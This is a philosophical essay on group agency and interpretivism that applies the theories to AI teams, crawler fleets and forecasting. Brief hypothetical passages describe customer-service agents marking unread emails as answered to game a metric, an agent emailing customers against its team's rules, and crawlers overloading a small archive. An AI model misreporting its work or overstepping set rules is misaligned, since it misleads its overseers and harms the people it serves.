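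Her point is good because a group can be consistent without combining what its members know. Suppose reviewer B notices that the new code copies every incoming request into a log, and reviewer C notices that requests now contain passwords. Neither fact is alarming by itself, so all three reviewers vote that the code is safe. The votes don't conflict, so they pass Pettit's check. If the reviewers had pooled what they knew, they would have realised that the code writes passwords into a log.

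### An ensemble, a pipeline and a team that checks its record

A majority-vote ensemble has no rational point of view of its own. If it votes on the three statements about the code and contradicts itself, its rule includes no step for resolving the contradiction. An engineer who reads the results may be annoyed, but she is in the same position as the television station. Consistent results wouldn't give the ensemble a point of view either. An ensemble that answers only one question can't contradict itself, but we wouldn't credit it with a commitment to consistency for that reason.

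A pipeline is a series of agents, each working on what the previous one produced. Suppose the first agent writes a specification for a phone app, the second writes the code, the third tests it and the fourth writes the announcement. The second agent can't get the app to work offline and drops the feature, but the fourth, which has seen the specification, announces it anyway. If work only moves forward, the contradiction between the app and the announcement stays. Letting the tester send code back to the programmer would help with conflicts between the code and the tests, but it wouldn't fix the announcement. With that change, the pipeline would have something like a rational point of view on a narrow range of questions.

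A third team keeps a record of its conclusions. Before adding a new one, it searches the record for conflicts, reconsiders the conclusions involved and changes any plans that depended on them. This is close to Pettit's procedure. If the members also pool their evidence, the team is close to Rovane's department.

We could test such a team by planting a contradiction in its record. One entry might say that a product is sold only in Europe, while another sets out a plan to advertise it in Texas. A team with a rational point of view should notice the conflict, decide which entry to give up and act on that decision, perhaps by cancelling the advertisements. If it lists the conflict in a weekly report but buys the advertisements anyway, it can detect errors, but detecting them doesn't guide what it does.

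These verdicts come from applying definitions made for humans to simple designs, not from experiments. Kim and colleagues' results on central coordinators are evidence that checking affects how well a system performs, but a system can catch many errors without keeping its conclusions consistent with one another.

### Does an agent need all this?

Dennett's account of belief does not mention deliberation. The kitchen robot can pass the tests for having a goal without checking whether its beliefs are consistent. Pettit gives a similar example of a robot that finds fallen bottles and glasses on a table and stands them upright. He counts it as an agent because it adjusts its movements to each object to achieve the same end. He also counts ant colonies and beehives as agents, although nobody supposes that bees deliberate about inconsistencies.

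An interpretivist can therefore object that a rational point of view is too much to require of a group. A delivery firm with good routines may be easy to predict from the intentional stance even if nobody there has compared its policies for years. Rovane avoids the objection by restricting her account to reflective agents, those whose point of view others can engage through argument, criticism and promises. Tollefsen can't avoid it so easily, because her interpretivism implies that being interpretable is enough for agency, which would make the delivery firm an agent. If she also requires the firm to have a point of view from which it deliberates, then being interpretable in Dennett's sense isn't enough.

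Tollefsen could reply that groups without a rational point of view are less interpretable than they seem. Suppose the delivery firm promises next-day service everywhere and also that its drivers will never work at night. We can predict it well until heavy snow prevents it from keeping both promises. If the firm has a way of dealing with conflicts, we can expect it to drop one promise, probably the one that matters less to its profits. If it has none, it may go on making both, and we will have to predict what each driver and dispatcher will do.

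This reply gives interpreters a good reason to look for a rational point of view, but it doesn't show that every agent has one. The snow may come once in ten years, and in the meantime the firm pursues its ends in varied circumstances at least as well as Pettit's robot does. It seems better to call the firm a simple agent that would need a rational point of view to reason about its own beliefs and goals.

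### Whose commitment is it?

Rovane writes that Oppenheimer "imposed" the commitment to rationality on the Manhattan Project. If he did, one might doubt that the commitment belonged to the group. There is more reason for doubt when an AI team searches its record for contradictions because an engineer told it to.

The alternative, in which a group commits itself, also has a problem. On Pettit's theory, members become a group agent by adopting procedures such as the straw vote. But Townsend argues that in a straw vote the group reasons about its judgments, while the members serve as parts of its machinery. The procedure that is supposed to create the group agent would then require one to exist already. He tentatively suggests that outsiders help create group agents by recognising them, much as trusting people may make them trustworthy.

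Townsend's puzzle is less serious than it looks. Three friends can agree to keep a joint calendar and discuss any double bookings without being part of a larger agent. If they keep this up for years and come to plan their lives around it, a group point of view may develop gradually. The puzzle hardly arises for AI teams, because an engineer can write the procedure before the team runs. But that brings back the worry that the commitment is the engineer's rather than the team's.

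An outside origin can't be disqualifying in itself. Children learn to notice their own contradictions partly because their parents point them out, and we don't conclude that the parents are doing the children's thinking. Pettit also doesn't require a group's members to be volunteers. Workers who go along with a company only because they would otherwise starve can still count as members, as long as they know they are contributing to what it does. An AI team whose members followed a fixed routine with no grasp of its purpose would be more like Pettit's beehive.

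A better test is who deals with contradictions once the team is running, especially those the designer didn't foresee. Suppose the engineer's procedure only compares entries in the record with one another. The record states that the team never contacts customers directly, but one worker has been emailing them for a month. If nothing happens until the engineer spots and fixes this, the team's consistency depends on her point of view. But suppose another worker raises the matter, the team stops the emails, and from then on it also checks its outgoing messages against the record. We would take the same conduct in a philosophy department as good evidence that it was committed to consistency, whoever had first insisted on it.

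## The objection that interpretivism makes agency too cheap

If a delivery firm can be an agent although nobody there compares its policies, and a beehive can be one although no bee deliberates, it is hard to see where agency stops. Critics say that for an interpretivist it stops almost nowhere. Philosophers call this the overgeneration objection:

1. For almost anything, we can find beliefs and goals that fit what it does.
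2. If interpretivism is true, anything that beliefs and goals fit in this way really has them.
3. So if interpretivism is true, almost anything is an agent.
4. But most things are not agents.
5. So interpretivism is false.

We can attribute beliefs and goals to anything by saying that it wants to do whatever it does and believes that it is doing it. By this method, a stone at the bottom of a pond wants to lie there. The results are even more absurd for groups, because there are so many of them. An office of twenty people contains 1,048,555 groups of two or more, and we could invent a goal for each to fit its combined behaviour, such as how much coffee its members drink.

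Most interpretivists reply that fitting the behaviour isn't enough. They disagree about what else to require.

### Lecterns, thermostats and apple trees

Dennett raised the problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If the lectern is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there, then it ought to stay put, which it does. Tollefsen has a similar example, a flowerpot that doesn't move because it thinks its present spot is the best one.

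Attributing desires to the lectern teaches us nothing, but other cases are less silly. In Philosophy Now, Dennett illustrates the intentional stance with a thermostat that "wants" to keep a certain temperature and regularly updates its "belief" about what the temperature is. He also describes a clam that believes there is danger and keeps its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed. He even recommends that people who live where spring storms come late plant apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that it is spring, which is sound advice whether or not trees draw conclusions.

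### Humanity and the gods

Real groups pose a problem for interpretivism. Someone who assumed in 1980 that humanity intended to warm the planet would have predicted the next few decades fairly well, since people burned more coal and oil and cut down a great deal of forest. But humanity doesn't seem to be an agent, and even if it were, it would be odd to say it intends something that so many of its members are trying to prevent.

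Gods and spirits pose a different problem. In *Can Fictional Superhuman Agents have Mental States?*, Levy (2018) describes hearing Tollefsen give a paper in London and asking her whether gods could have mental states if groups can. A day later, she answered that groups are different because they exist. Levy, a scholar of religion, thinks this gets interpretivism backwards, because interpretivists are supposed to start from our practice of ascribing beliefs and goals and see how well it works, without first deciding what exists. Levy adds that groups exist partly through the stories people tell about them and the institutions that act in their name, which gods also have.

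Tollefsen's answer was right, but she could have given a more interpretivist one. An interpretation needs some behaviour to predict, and Ford has prices and factories. If Zeus's behaviour is the thunder, ascribing moods to him predicts it much worse than a weather forecast does. If his behaviour is what his worshippers do, we can predict a good deal of it, such as a sacrifice before a voyage, but only by ascribing beliefs about Zeus to the worshippers, who would make the same sacrifice whether or not he existed.

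Some gods do have behaviour of the right kind. Under Indian law a Hindu deity can own land and go to court through a human representative. We might predict how the temple will manage its land by asking what the deity wants, much as we ask what Ford wants. But then we are interpreting the temple, an organisation with staff and accounts, under its god's name. Levy might not object, since the article compares gods to legal fictions and doesn't claim that they exist in any further sense.

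### Predictions we didn't already have

Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match.

If new predictive power is enough for something to have desires, then whether it has them depends on what the person predicting it already knows. The electrician's remark about what lightning wants helped Dennett protect his water pump, but it would have taught a physicist nothing. Lightning would therefore have desires for Dennett and not for the physicist. And if someone knew enough physics to predict everything, it seems that nobody would have beliefs at all.

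Dennett has a reply to the last point. He imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the movements of every particle. They both hear a woman answer the telephone, and her half of the conversation reveals that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can calculate the same result, but can't understand how the human got it with so little work. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett concludes that the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires hold across many physical variations, and that a predictor who looked only at the particles would miss them. The husband would still come home with a bottle if he took another road or bought the wine at another shop.

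A fairer version of Dennett's demand would compare the intentional account with the best simpler one that uses the same information and effort. For the thermostat, "the boiler comes on below 19 degrees and goes off above 21" is as short as the intentional account and predicts just as well. Someone trying in 1980 to predict humanity's future emissions could have extended the line on a graph. But no rule that simple predicts that the husband in Dennett's example will bring home a bottle of wine.

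This version excludes the lectern, the lightning and perhaps the thermostat, but it may wrongly exclude some simple agents too. Pettit's robot runs a program that makes it stand fallen bottles upright. If the program is short, an engineer who has read it may be able to predict the robot's behavior without mentioning goals, but it would be strange if the robot stopped being an agent because its program was easy to read. Some groups may also fail the test, if we can predict their behavior just as well from their members.

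### Consistency as a duty

List and Pettit rely on standards of rationality. An agent's beliefs should fit the facts, its attitudes should fit one another, and its actions should follow from them. If we interpret humanity as an agent that wants to warm the planet, it seems to fail these standards, because it also closes coal-fired power stations and signs climate treaties.

That doesn't follow, however, because people who want to save money also buy things they don't need. An interpreter could explain the closures by adding another goal, such as clean air. List and Pettit give a better version of the test in a passage quoted in Altner's *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility* (2022). They say we regard a group as an agent only when we think inconsistency in its attitudes is a fault that the group itself should acknowledge and correct. Many people do complain that humanity's behaviour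 is inconsistent, but they have to complain to governments and companies because nobody has the job of answering for humanity.

The standards don't exclude the lectern, because it has only one belief and one desire, which never conflict, and it always acts on them. The standards are hard to meet only for something with enough attitudes for conflicts to arise.

The standards would also exclude most of us if applied strictly. Altner describes someone who arranges to play tennis with a friend at noon, forgets, and plans lunch for the same time. This person has incompatible plans but is obviously still an agent. When the friend calls, the person is surprised and embarrassed, which Altner takes as evidence of caring about consistency. A company can't show embarrassment as a person does, but it can apologise to one of two customers to whom it promised the same delivery slot.

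Altner also suggests looking for something in a system's surroundings that favours rational behaviour, such as a programmer for a robot, a harsh habitat for an animal, or perhaps a competitive market for a company. We can therefore expect a company to be roughly rational even if it behaves irrationally in the week we observe it. Humanity has no competitors, so we have no similar reason to overlook its inconsistencies.

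### Speech and common sense

Tollefsen points to another possible restriction, Davidson's view that only a creature with interpretable speech can have thoughts. As Levy explains it, a thinker must also have the concepts of truth and falsity, so making the right noises is not enough. Davidson's view excludes lecterns, thermostats and apple trees, and it also excludes humanity, since no statement counts as humanity's own.

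The requirement also excludes dogs and babies. Davidson accepted that animals don't have thoughts in the full sense, but this is a serious drawback for an interpretivist. Dennett notes that we can build better traps by considering what an animal knows and wants to avoid. If that works on foxes for the same reason that it works on burglars, the fox's silence seems irrelevant. An interpretivist could keep the requirement for organisations only, but would then need to explain why silence counts against agency in an organisation but not in a fox.

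The requirement also fails to exclude some things it should. For centuries Greeks put questions to Apollo at Delphi and received answers. We would attribute those answers to the priestess and her colleagues. But a press officer writes Ford's statements, so we need a further reason to attribute those to Ford.

The philosopher Bruno Mölder appeals instead to folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. He thinks it includes limits on what it applies to. Part of folk psychology is that people have beliefs and that tables and lecterns don't, so anyone who attributes beliefs to a lectern is misusing it. Mölder was mainly replying to science-fiction cases, such as a human body that a computer on Mars controls by radio.

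His restriction helps much less with groups. Journalists write that humanity is destroying the planet as readily as they write that Ford wants to sell more trucks, and for most of history people have applied folk psychology to gods and spirits. If we answer that people don't mean such things literally, Quinton will say the same about Ford. The restriction might also exclude some systems for a bad reason. Common sense developed from dealing with people and animals, so if it doesn't cover an unfamiliar kind of system, that tells us little about the system.

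### Pushing the lectern

Pettit asks for robustness. An agent should keep pursuing its ends when its circumstances change and when some of its own workings do.

We can try this on the lectern by pushing it into a corner. If it wanted to be in the middle of the room, it should at least try to come back. An interpreter could explain why it stays put by saying that it now believes the corner is the centre of the civilised world, but could not have predicted this change of belief.

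Humanity does not behave like an agent that wants to warm the planet. An agent with that goal would use any means available. Sulphur hexafluoride, a gas used in electrical equipment, warms the planet more than twenty thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so a humanity that wanted warming would make as much of it as possible and release it. It would also have stuck to coal when solar power became cheaper, but humanity has built enormous numbers of solar panels. The warming is a side effect of producing the electricity and transport that people wanted.

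How a group behaves when its members change matters as well. Ford goes on pursuing profit after it replaces its executives. Suppose, by contrast, that six neighbours often fill the same café on Saturday mornings, each for their own reasons. If two of them move away, the people who move into their houses won't start going to the café to replace them.

Robustness is probably the most useful of the restrictions, but it isn't enough by itself. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom whichever side we push it from, whether it is steel or glass. We need Dennett's demand to exclude the marble, since we can already predict from gravity where it will end up. A robustness requirement can also be too strict. A company that would collapse if either of its two founders left can still be an agent while they both stay, so it is better to treat robustness inside a group as a matter of degree.

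### Only the conscious

Some philosophers think that all these repairs miss the real reason a lectern is not an agent, which is that it isn't conscious. On this view, even a much more complicated lectern would have no desires if it felt nothing, and only conscious systems are properly interpreted as having minds.

Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel have developed a view of this kind. They think beliefs and desires are about things ultimately because conscious experience is about things. A belief I'm not currently thinking about can still be a mental state, because it is connected in the right way to my conscious ones. Kriegel allows that other things can have meaning in a derived sense, which depends on how an ideal interpreter would interpret them. Ford's beliefs might then be like the words on a map, which mean something only because of how someone would read them.

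The restriction excludes lecterns, thermostats and probably humanity, but it also excludes Ford and the Navy unless organisations are conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States probably is conscious, but most defenders of group agency would rather not depend on that claim. For them, the restriction would answer the objection about lecterns only by giving up the conclusion that organisations are agents.

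An interpretivist can also reply that consciousness makes no difference to the predictions. If petrol prices rise, we should expect Ford to discount its trucks whether or not Ford is conscious. This won't satisfy someone who thinks wanting requires feeling. But restricting agency to conscious things has a practical drawback, because it is usually much harder to find out whether an insect or an AI system is conscious than whether ascribing goals to it predicts what it does.

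### Accepting cheap agency

An interpretivist can instead deny that agents are rare. Altner accepts that AI systems, corporations, animals and even thermostats can have minds and act. They differ in which standards of rationality they can meet, and in how many situations. Something is a true believer when the intentional stance works on it across a wide range of situations and its attitudes are richly connected to one another and to the world. Altner notes that some theorists dislike the idea that our minds are something like a thermostat, but thinks the idea is harmless if we treat the intentional stance as a way of finding patterns we would otherwise miss.

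This fits Dennett's view that a true believer's behaviour must be predictable "voluminously" as well as reliably. A thermostat's behaviour is reliably predictable, but there is very little of it to predict. The thermostat has perhaps half a dozen beliefs, and it isn't clear what they are about because, as Dennett points out, the same device could control the water level in a tank. Suppose we gave it cameras to see whether anyone was at home, and let it order its own fuel. Its states would then have so many connections to rooms, people and oil that we couldn't move it to a water tank without rebuilding it. Dennett doesn't think there is any moment in this process when it suddenly starts to have real beliefs.

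If we accept that even thermostats are agents, "Ford is an agent" is a less interesting claim until we say how rich the pattern in Ford's behaviour is. That pattern is fairly rich, covering prices, factories, lawsuits and lobbying. We also don't have to blame everything we call an agent. Altner argues that a group can be organised well enough to act rationally and still lack what it needs to be a moral agent, so we can call a thermostat an agent without holding it morally responsible.

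This seems the right thing to say about thermostats and beehives. But it can't replace all the restrictions, because some ascriptions fail for reasons unrelated to richness. The lectern has no pattern of behaviour that we could find by taking the intentional stance. Humanity's behaviour is very rich, but ascribing to humanity the goal of warming the planet leads to false predictions.

### Five hundred crawlers

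The difference matters for AI collectives, whose members can do a great deal together without meaning to. Suppose a company rents out research agents, all instances of one model, which crawl the web for answers. An old bridge collapses, and five hundred customers ask their agents about it. Every agent goes to the website of a small town's archive, which has the plans of the bridge. Each agent makes no more than one request per second, but the archive's server can handle only fifty per second in total, so it fails. The agents keep trying. When the archivist moves the plans to a second server and posts a link, the agents follow it and overload that server too.

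To the archivist, it looks as if something wants the archive offline and has just pursued it to a new address. None of the agents wants any such thing. The restrictions give these verdicts on whether the fleet does:

| Restriction | Does the fleet want the archive offline? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New predictive power | Yes for the archivist, no for the company | The archivist sees only the traffic, but the company can predict it from the agents' tasks and their habit of retrying |
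| Standards of rationality | No | An attacker wouldn't limit itself to one request per second per agent, and nothing in the fleet treats the mismatch as a fault |
| Interpretable speech | No | Each agent can explain its own task, but none speaks for the fleet |
| Limits of folk psychology | Unclear | People readily say that bots are attacking a site, and may or may not mean it literally |
| Robustness | No | The traffic would stop if the agents could get the plans elsewhere |
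| Consciousness | No, unless the fleet is conscious | Even if single agents had experiences, it wouldn't follow that the fleet had any |

The archivist could test for robustness by putting a copy of the plans on a large file-sharing service and directing the agents there. If the fleet wanted the archive offline, it would ignore the copy and carry on, but if the agents only want the plans, they will leave. If they do leave, even someone who attributes agency readily should agree that the fleet never had the goal of taking the archive offline.

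After the first crawler gets the plans, the other 499 keep requesting them. A single agent that wanted the plans would stop once it had them, so the fleet as a whole doesn't seem to want them. The crawlers are like the people in the park who all run to the same shelter.

The company could change this by letting the agents share downloaded pages, so that each page was downloaded only once, and by passing failed requests to idle agents. The fleet would then more plausibly be a simple agent with the goal of collecting pages. It might still overload a small archive sometimes, but that would not be its goal. This fleet is imaginary, and the verdicts come from applying philosophers' definitions to it, but a company with real crawlers could run both tests on them.

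## Predicting the group and predicting its members

A company that rents out web crawlers can predict their traffic from each crawler's task, so it does not need to ascribe a goal to the fleet. Some critics think the same is true of every group, including Ford. To decide whether they are right, we need to know what makes one account of a group's behaviour predict better than a more or less detailed one. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) approaches this question through pictures made of dots.

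### Dots, bets and a chess player

Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A computer prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which makes five black squares. It then changes some of the dots at random. We could describe the result by giving the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. Picking out one of 900 dots takes ten bits, so listing nine changed dots takes only 90 bits. The more dots the computer changes, the longer the list gets, until stating the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found it.

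We can shorten the description further by leaving out the exceptions and accepting some errors. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but each prediction takes much more work. Suppose Jones is wrong a quarter of the time but makes sixty bets an hour, while Brown makes ten. If each bet wins or loses £1, Jones earns £30 an hour on average and Brown earns £9. Brown's pattern is more accurate, but Dennett thinks Jones's is just as real, because Jones couldn't get rich by betting on an illusion.

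For Dennett, beliefs and goals are patterns that we use as Jones uses the simple rule. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple law. Anyone who knows the state of every cell can work out the next state without error. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion of these cells. We could predict its next move by calculating every cell through a few hundred thousand steps. We could also ask what a good player would do. A decent player can work that out mentally, but the prediction may be wrong if the program plays badly.

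Nobody would try to interpret an organism's cells, because a cell has no beliefs or goals. A group's members usually have both, which makes it harder to argue for group agency. The main alternative to "Ford wants to make a profit" is a fairly short account of what some executives believe and want, which also uses the intentional stance.

### Does the group add anything?

The critics who compare Ford to a car with a driver also raise the predictive power challenge. They say that to predict what a group will do, we first have to assume something about its members' beliefs and aims. Those assumptions already let us predict the group's behavior, so interpreting the group as well adds no predictive power. Ford would then fail Dennett's test of new predictive power, just as the lectern does.

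As it stands, this argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, the rule about black squares adds nothing to a complete list of the dots, and chess strategy adds nothing to a complete calculation of the cells. A short description never adds information to a complete one, but it is useful because we usually don't have the complete description or can't practically use it. If we can predict Ford's discount in ten seconds without knowing the name of a single executive, that is useful even if someone who had interpreted them all could have predicted it too.

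The challenge is more serious for small groups. If two sisters run a bakery, interpreting both of them takes little more work than interpreting the bakery, and it may give better predictions because we might learn, for example, that one sister has applied for a job in another city.

### Members with something to hide

Moen argues that ascribing beliefs to a group can lead us to false predictions. Suppose a political party has three members, A, B and C, and settles its policy by voting on two claims and drawing the conclusion. The claims are that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming, and that if they do, the party should support cutting them. All three members believe the first claim. B and C reject the second, and they care above all that the party doesn't support cuts. Since neither can be sure how the others will vote, B and C vote against both claims. The party therefore adopts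 the view that emissions don't cause warming, which none of its members believes.

An interpreter who assumed the party was rational would have expected it to accept a claim supported by so much evidence. To understand why it didn't, we have to look at the members. Moen claims only that members' strategies make the intentional stance less reliable with groups than with individual people, not that it always fails with groups.

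In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) also tries to explain through the members the cases that persuaded List and Pettit that groups have minds of their own. In one case, the three business partners buy the warehouse if they derive their decision from their votes on price and demand, but not if they vote directly on the purchase. Moen points out that the partners know the procedure and can adapt to it. If partner B mainly wants to avoid the purchase, B can vote that the price is unfair, and the partnership won't buy under either procedure. If B and C care more that the partnership endorses their favourable views, B's on the price and C's on demand, they can vote for the purchase even in a direct vote. The partners' priorities therefore predict the outcome better than the procedure does.

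Moen adds that whoever sets the agenda can often choose the outcome by choosing the questions. Such manoeuvres are hard to rule out because, by a theorem of voting theory, every non-dictatorial procedure with three or more possible outcomes gives someone, in some situation, a reason to vote insincerely. Moen concludes that members control what their group does and that a group mind is at best a useful fiction. Pettit compares a group's members to a person's neurons, since we don't explain people's actions neuron by neuron. Moen replies that members, unlike neurons, have strategies.

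Anyone forecasting the party's vote should find out what B and C want, but forecasting what the party will do next year is a different task. Because the party has denied that emissions cause warming, it will probably oppose spending on climate research and look for candidates who can defend the denial. Someone who knew only that every member privately accepted the science would expect the opposite. A forecaster who also knew B's and C's motives could do better, but strategic voters have reason to hide their motives, whereas the party publishes its position. Strategic behaviour can therefore make the members harder to predict than the group.

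We also don't have to assume that a party believes whatever the evidence supports. Moen describes a woman called Linda who denies that emissions cause warming because she doesn't want to consume less. Moen contrasts her with the party because Linda doesn't contain smaller agents pursuing their own strategies. But we can predict her denial from what she would have to give up by admitting the truth, and we can predict the party's denial in the same way.

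For an AI team, Moen's argument depends on whether the members have reasons to mislead one another or the team. Suppose a company ranks its customer-service agents by how many emails they mark as answered, and some start marking emails they haven't read. A forecaster who ascribes to the team the goal of helping customers will then be wrong and will need to look at the agents' incentives. Agents without such incentives would be more like neurons in the respect that matters to Moen. This is an analogy with voters, so an engineer would have to check how a particular team's agents behave.

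### Why someone or other will do it

Pettit's case for the group level rests on what stays the same when the members change. Suppose a hospital wants a doctor on its emergency ward at all times. On Tuesday Dr Lund is ill, and Dr Shah covers the night shift because she owes him a favour. The favour explains why Dr Shah came in, but we couldn't have learned from it that the hospital would have called someone else if she had refused. If we ascribe the goal to the hospital, we can predict that a doctor will be on the ward even on nights when we don't know who is ill.

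Pettit and Frank Jackson call an explanation of this kind a program explanation. Their example is a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules broke the glass, but if they had been elsewhere, others would have broken it a moment later, because the water was so hot. The temperature makes it almost certain that some molecules will break the glass but doesn't strike the glass itself, much as a computer program ensures a result without doing the physical work. Philosophers dispute whether the temperature is also a cause, but we can predict the crack from it either way. Computer scientists similarly require that a causal abstraction, a simplified model of a system, correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the system.

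Selection can also keep a pattern going. If the manager who fills gaps in the hospital's rota stopped doing so, the hospital would replace her. Pettit has argued that selection can explain why a pattern lasts even if selection has never had to operate. For example, every manager so far may have been conscientious, and the hospital may never have dismissed one. Once the present manager retires, a forecaster can no longer rely on her character, but the hospital's goal still gives some idea of what her successor will do.

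These arguments support explaining some events at the level of the group, but they don't show that the group has beliefs or goals. The same arguments apply to hot water, which has neither.

### Traffic without an agent

Traffic engineers predict jams without interpreting drivers. Suppose 1,500 cars an hour are driving towards a blocked road, with 15 cars on each kilometre. When they stop, they pack together at 115 per kilometre. The back of the jam then moves away from the blockage at 1,500 ÷ (115 − 15) = 15 kilometres an hour, even though every driver wants to go forward. Predicting this from each driver's beliefs and desires would take far longer and probably be less accurate.

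The equation beats the members, and it would work just as well if different people were driving. But the jam is not an agent, and adding that it "wants" to grow wouldn't improve the prediction. A group-level account that mentions beliefs and goals therefore has to beat more than an account of the members. It has three rivals:

- **Interpreting the members.** We ascribe beliefs and goals to each member and work out what they will do together.
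- **Modelling the design.** We predict what the group will do from its rules, program or division of labour.
- **A statistical model of the group.** We predict the group's behaviour from measurements and past records without mentioning beliefs or goals. The traffic equation is a model of this general kind, though it also uses the fact that cars don't vanish.

Predictive gain is how much better the group-level intentional account predicts than the best of these rivals, given the same information and effort. If S is the score that an account earns on a set of outcomes, then:

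gain = S(group's beliefs and goals) − the highest of S(members), S(design) and S(statistics)

The comparison is fair only if all the accounts are tested on the same outcomes, preferably ones that nobody used to build the accounts. It would also be unfair to let one forecaster read the members' private messages while another saw only press releases. Effort matters too because, as Jones and Brown point out, an account may predict better only because someone spent a hundred times as long on it.

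### A hundred agents and a queue

In this hypothetical example, a company uses 100 AI agents to answer customers' emails. Each agent can answer ten emails a day and has a 10% chance of breaking down on any given day. If one breaks down, the software returns its emails to the queue, and agents with spare capacity take them. Each agent's only instruction from the company is to answer the emails it receives.

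Every morning, four forecasters predict whether the queue will be empty by midnight. One ascribes a goal to the team, and the other three use the rival methods. Each has ten minutes and knows how many emails have arrived, how the past month went, and which computer systems are down.

On 60 of the next 100 days, 800 emails arrive and all the systems work. The team needs 80 working agents, which it will have on 99.9% of such days, and it empties the queue every time. On another 20 days, 950 emails arrive. The team then needs 95 working agents, which it will have on only about 6% of such days, and it empties the queue once. All four forecasters predict success on the 800-email days and failure on the 950-email days, so each is right on 79 of the 80 days.

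To do this well, the forecaster who interprets the members has to consider how they work together. On the lighter days, if each agent dealt only with its own eight emails, the team would empty the queue only when none of the hundred agents broke down. The chance of that is about one in 38,000.

On the remaining 20 days, 800 emails arrive but the order database is down. This has never happened before, although the team worked around a broken translation tool last month. On ten of these days, the same information is also in a delivery firm's records, which only three of the agents can open. Which three can open them varies from day to day. Those agents copy out the details for the others, and the team empties the queue on nine of the ten days. On the other ten days, the information isn't available anywhere else, and the team fails every time.

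The first forecaster assumes that the team wants an empty queue and will use whatever means it has. She predicts success when the delivery records are available and failure when they aren't, and is right on 19 days.

The forecaster who interprets the members has time to examine only ten agents. The chance of missing all three that can open the records is 73%, so on seven of the ten days when the records are available, this forecaster finds no way round the problem and predicts failure. Only one of those seven predictions is correct. The three predictions of success are also correct, and so are all ten predictions of failure on the days without records, for a total of 14 correct predictions.

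An engineer working from the design knows that the software sets aside any email whose order an agent can't look up. She predicts failure on all 20 days and is right on 11. Because the team has always managed 800 emails, even with a broken tool, the statistician predicts success on all 20 days and is right on 9.

| Account | Correct on the 80 days with all systems working | Correct on the 20 days with the database down | Total |
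|---|---|---|---|
| The team's goal | 79 | 19 | 98 |
| The members | 79 | 14 | 93 |
| The design | 79 | 11 | 90 |
| Statistics | 79 | 9 | 88 |

The predictive gain is 98 − 93, or five days in a hundred. It comes entirely from the 20 days when the database was down. On the other 80 days the gain was zero, so a company that tested its team only in normal conditions would have no evidence from this comparison that the team was an agent, even though predictions based on the goal were almost perfect.

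The gain also depends on how much effort each forecaster is allowed. With a whole day for each forecast, the second forecaster could examine all 100 agents, find the three that matter and do at least as well as the first. After the database failed once, the engineer could add the delivery records to her model. That would help the next time the database failed, but she would have to add something else when a different part broke, while the first forecaster could keep using the same goal. Anyone who reports a gain should therefore say how much effort each account took. A gain that lasts until a rival has examined nearly every member is much better evidence for a group agent than one that disappears once the rival has examined two.

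The gain can also disappear because of what the members know and want. If the company had told every agent to make sure the queue was empty by midnight and to share whatever the others needed, the second forecaster could have predicted correctly by reading one agent's instructions. Using copies of one model can have a similar effect, since we may learn a lot about the rest by interpreting one copy.

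### Which level to try first

The group's goal predicts well in this example partly because the agents can replace one another. If only one of them knew Portuguese, the best way to predict what would happen to the Portuguese emails would be to find out whether that agent was working. The goal also predicts well because the team corrects its failures in ways that bring the queue back toward empty. If the software lost a broken agent's emails, the failures would add up. Real AI teams probably differ a great deal in how well they correct failures, judging by Kim and colleagues' results on central coordinators.

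Interpreting the members is usually better when there are few of them, when one of them makes most of the decisions, or when they have reasons to mislead the group. It is also better for some questions about large, well-organised groups. For example, an auditor who wants to know which agent is likely to send a customer's address to the wrong person will learn little from the team's goal of emptying the queue.

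Whether it is better to predict from the group's aims or from its members' plans can also change over time. We can usually predict where a touring band will be on Friday from its aim of finishing the tour. But if the singer and drummer have stopped speaking to each other, we would predict better by finding out what each of them is planning.

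## Formal tests for a collective agent

A forecaster who knows that a team wants an empty queue may predict the team's behaviour well for months and still not know what would happen if someone rewrote half the agents' instructions. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond propose a mathematical criterion that covers such changes. Like interpretivists, they call a group an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does. Other researchers have tested AI collectives by measuring the information that members' behaviour reveals jointly but no single member's behaviour reveals alone.

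### A courier, a lamp-post and a thermostat

A causal model consists of variables and an account of which ones affect which. We can use it to work out what would happen under an intervention, where someone changes a variable from outside the system. A causal game is a causal model in which agents choose the values of some variables and care about the values of others.

Suppose a courier can drive through a tunnel or over a bridge, and the choice affects when a parcel arrives. The model includes the route and the arrival time as ordinary variables. It also includes the mechanisms behind them, such as the courier's rule for choosing a route and the time each route takes. One mechanism can affect another. For example, if roadworks slow traffic in the tunnel, the courier may adopt a new rule.

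A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For the courier it might be minus the number of minutes the delivery takes. The courier responds rationally to this function if the following holds, where c stands for all the other mechanisms:

for every c, the courier's rule gives the highest expected utility that any rule could give in c

So the courier should take whichever is faster, the tunnel or the bridge, in situations that never come up as well as those that do. Jørgensen and colleagues count anything that meets this condition as an agent with that utility function. They mostly use this strict standard of rationality, but the framework also allows looser ones, such as coming close to the best result.

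The definition lets anything count as a perfect utility maximiser, because the utility function can give every outcome the same number. Every rule then does equally well, including a lamp-post's rule of standing by the road whatever happens. This ascription has the same fault as the one in Dennett's lectern example. As Jørgensen and colleagues point out, it never yields a false prediction, but only because it yields no real predictions.

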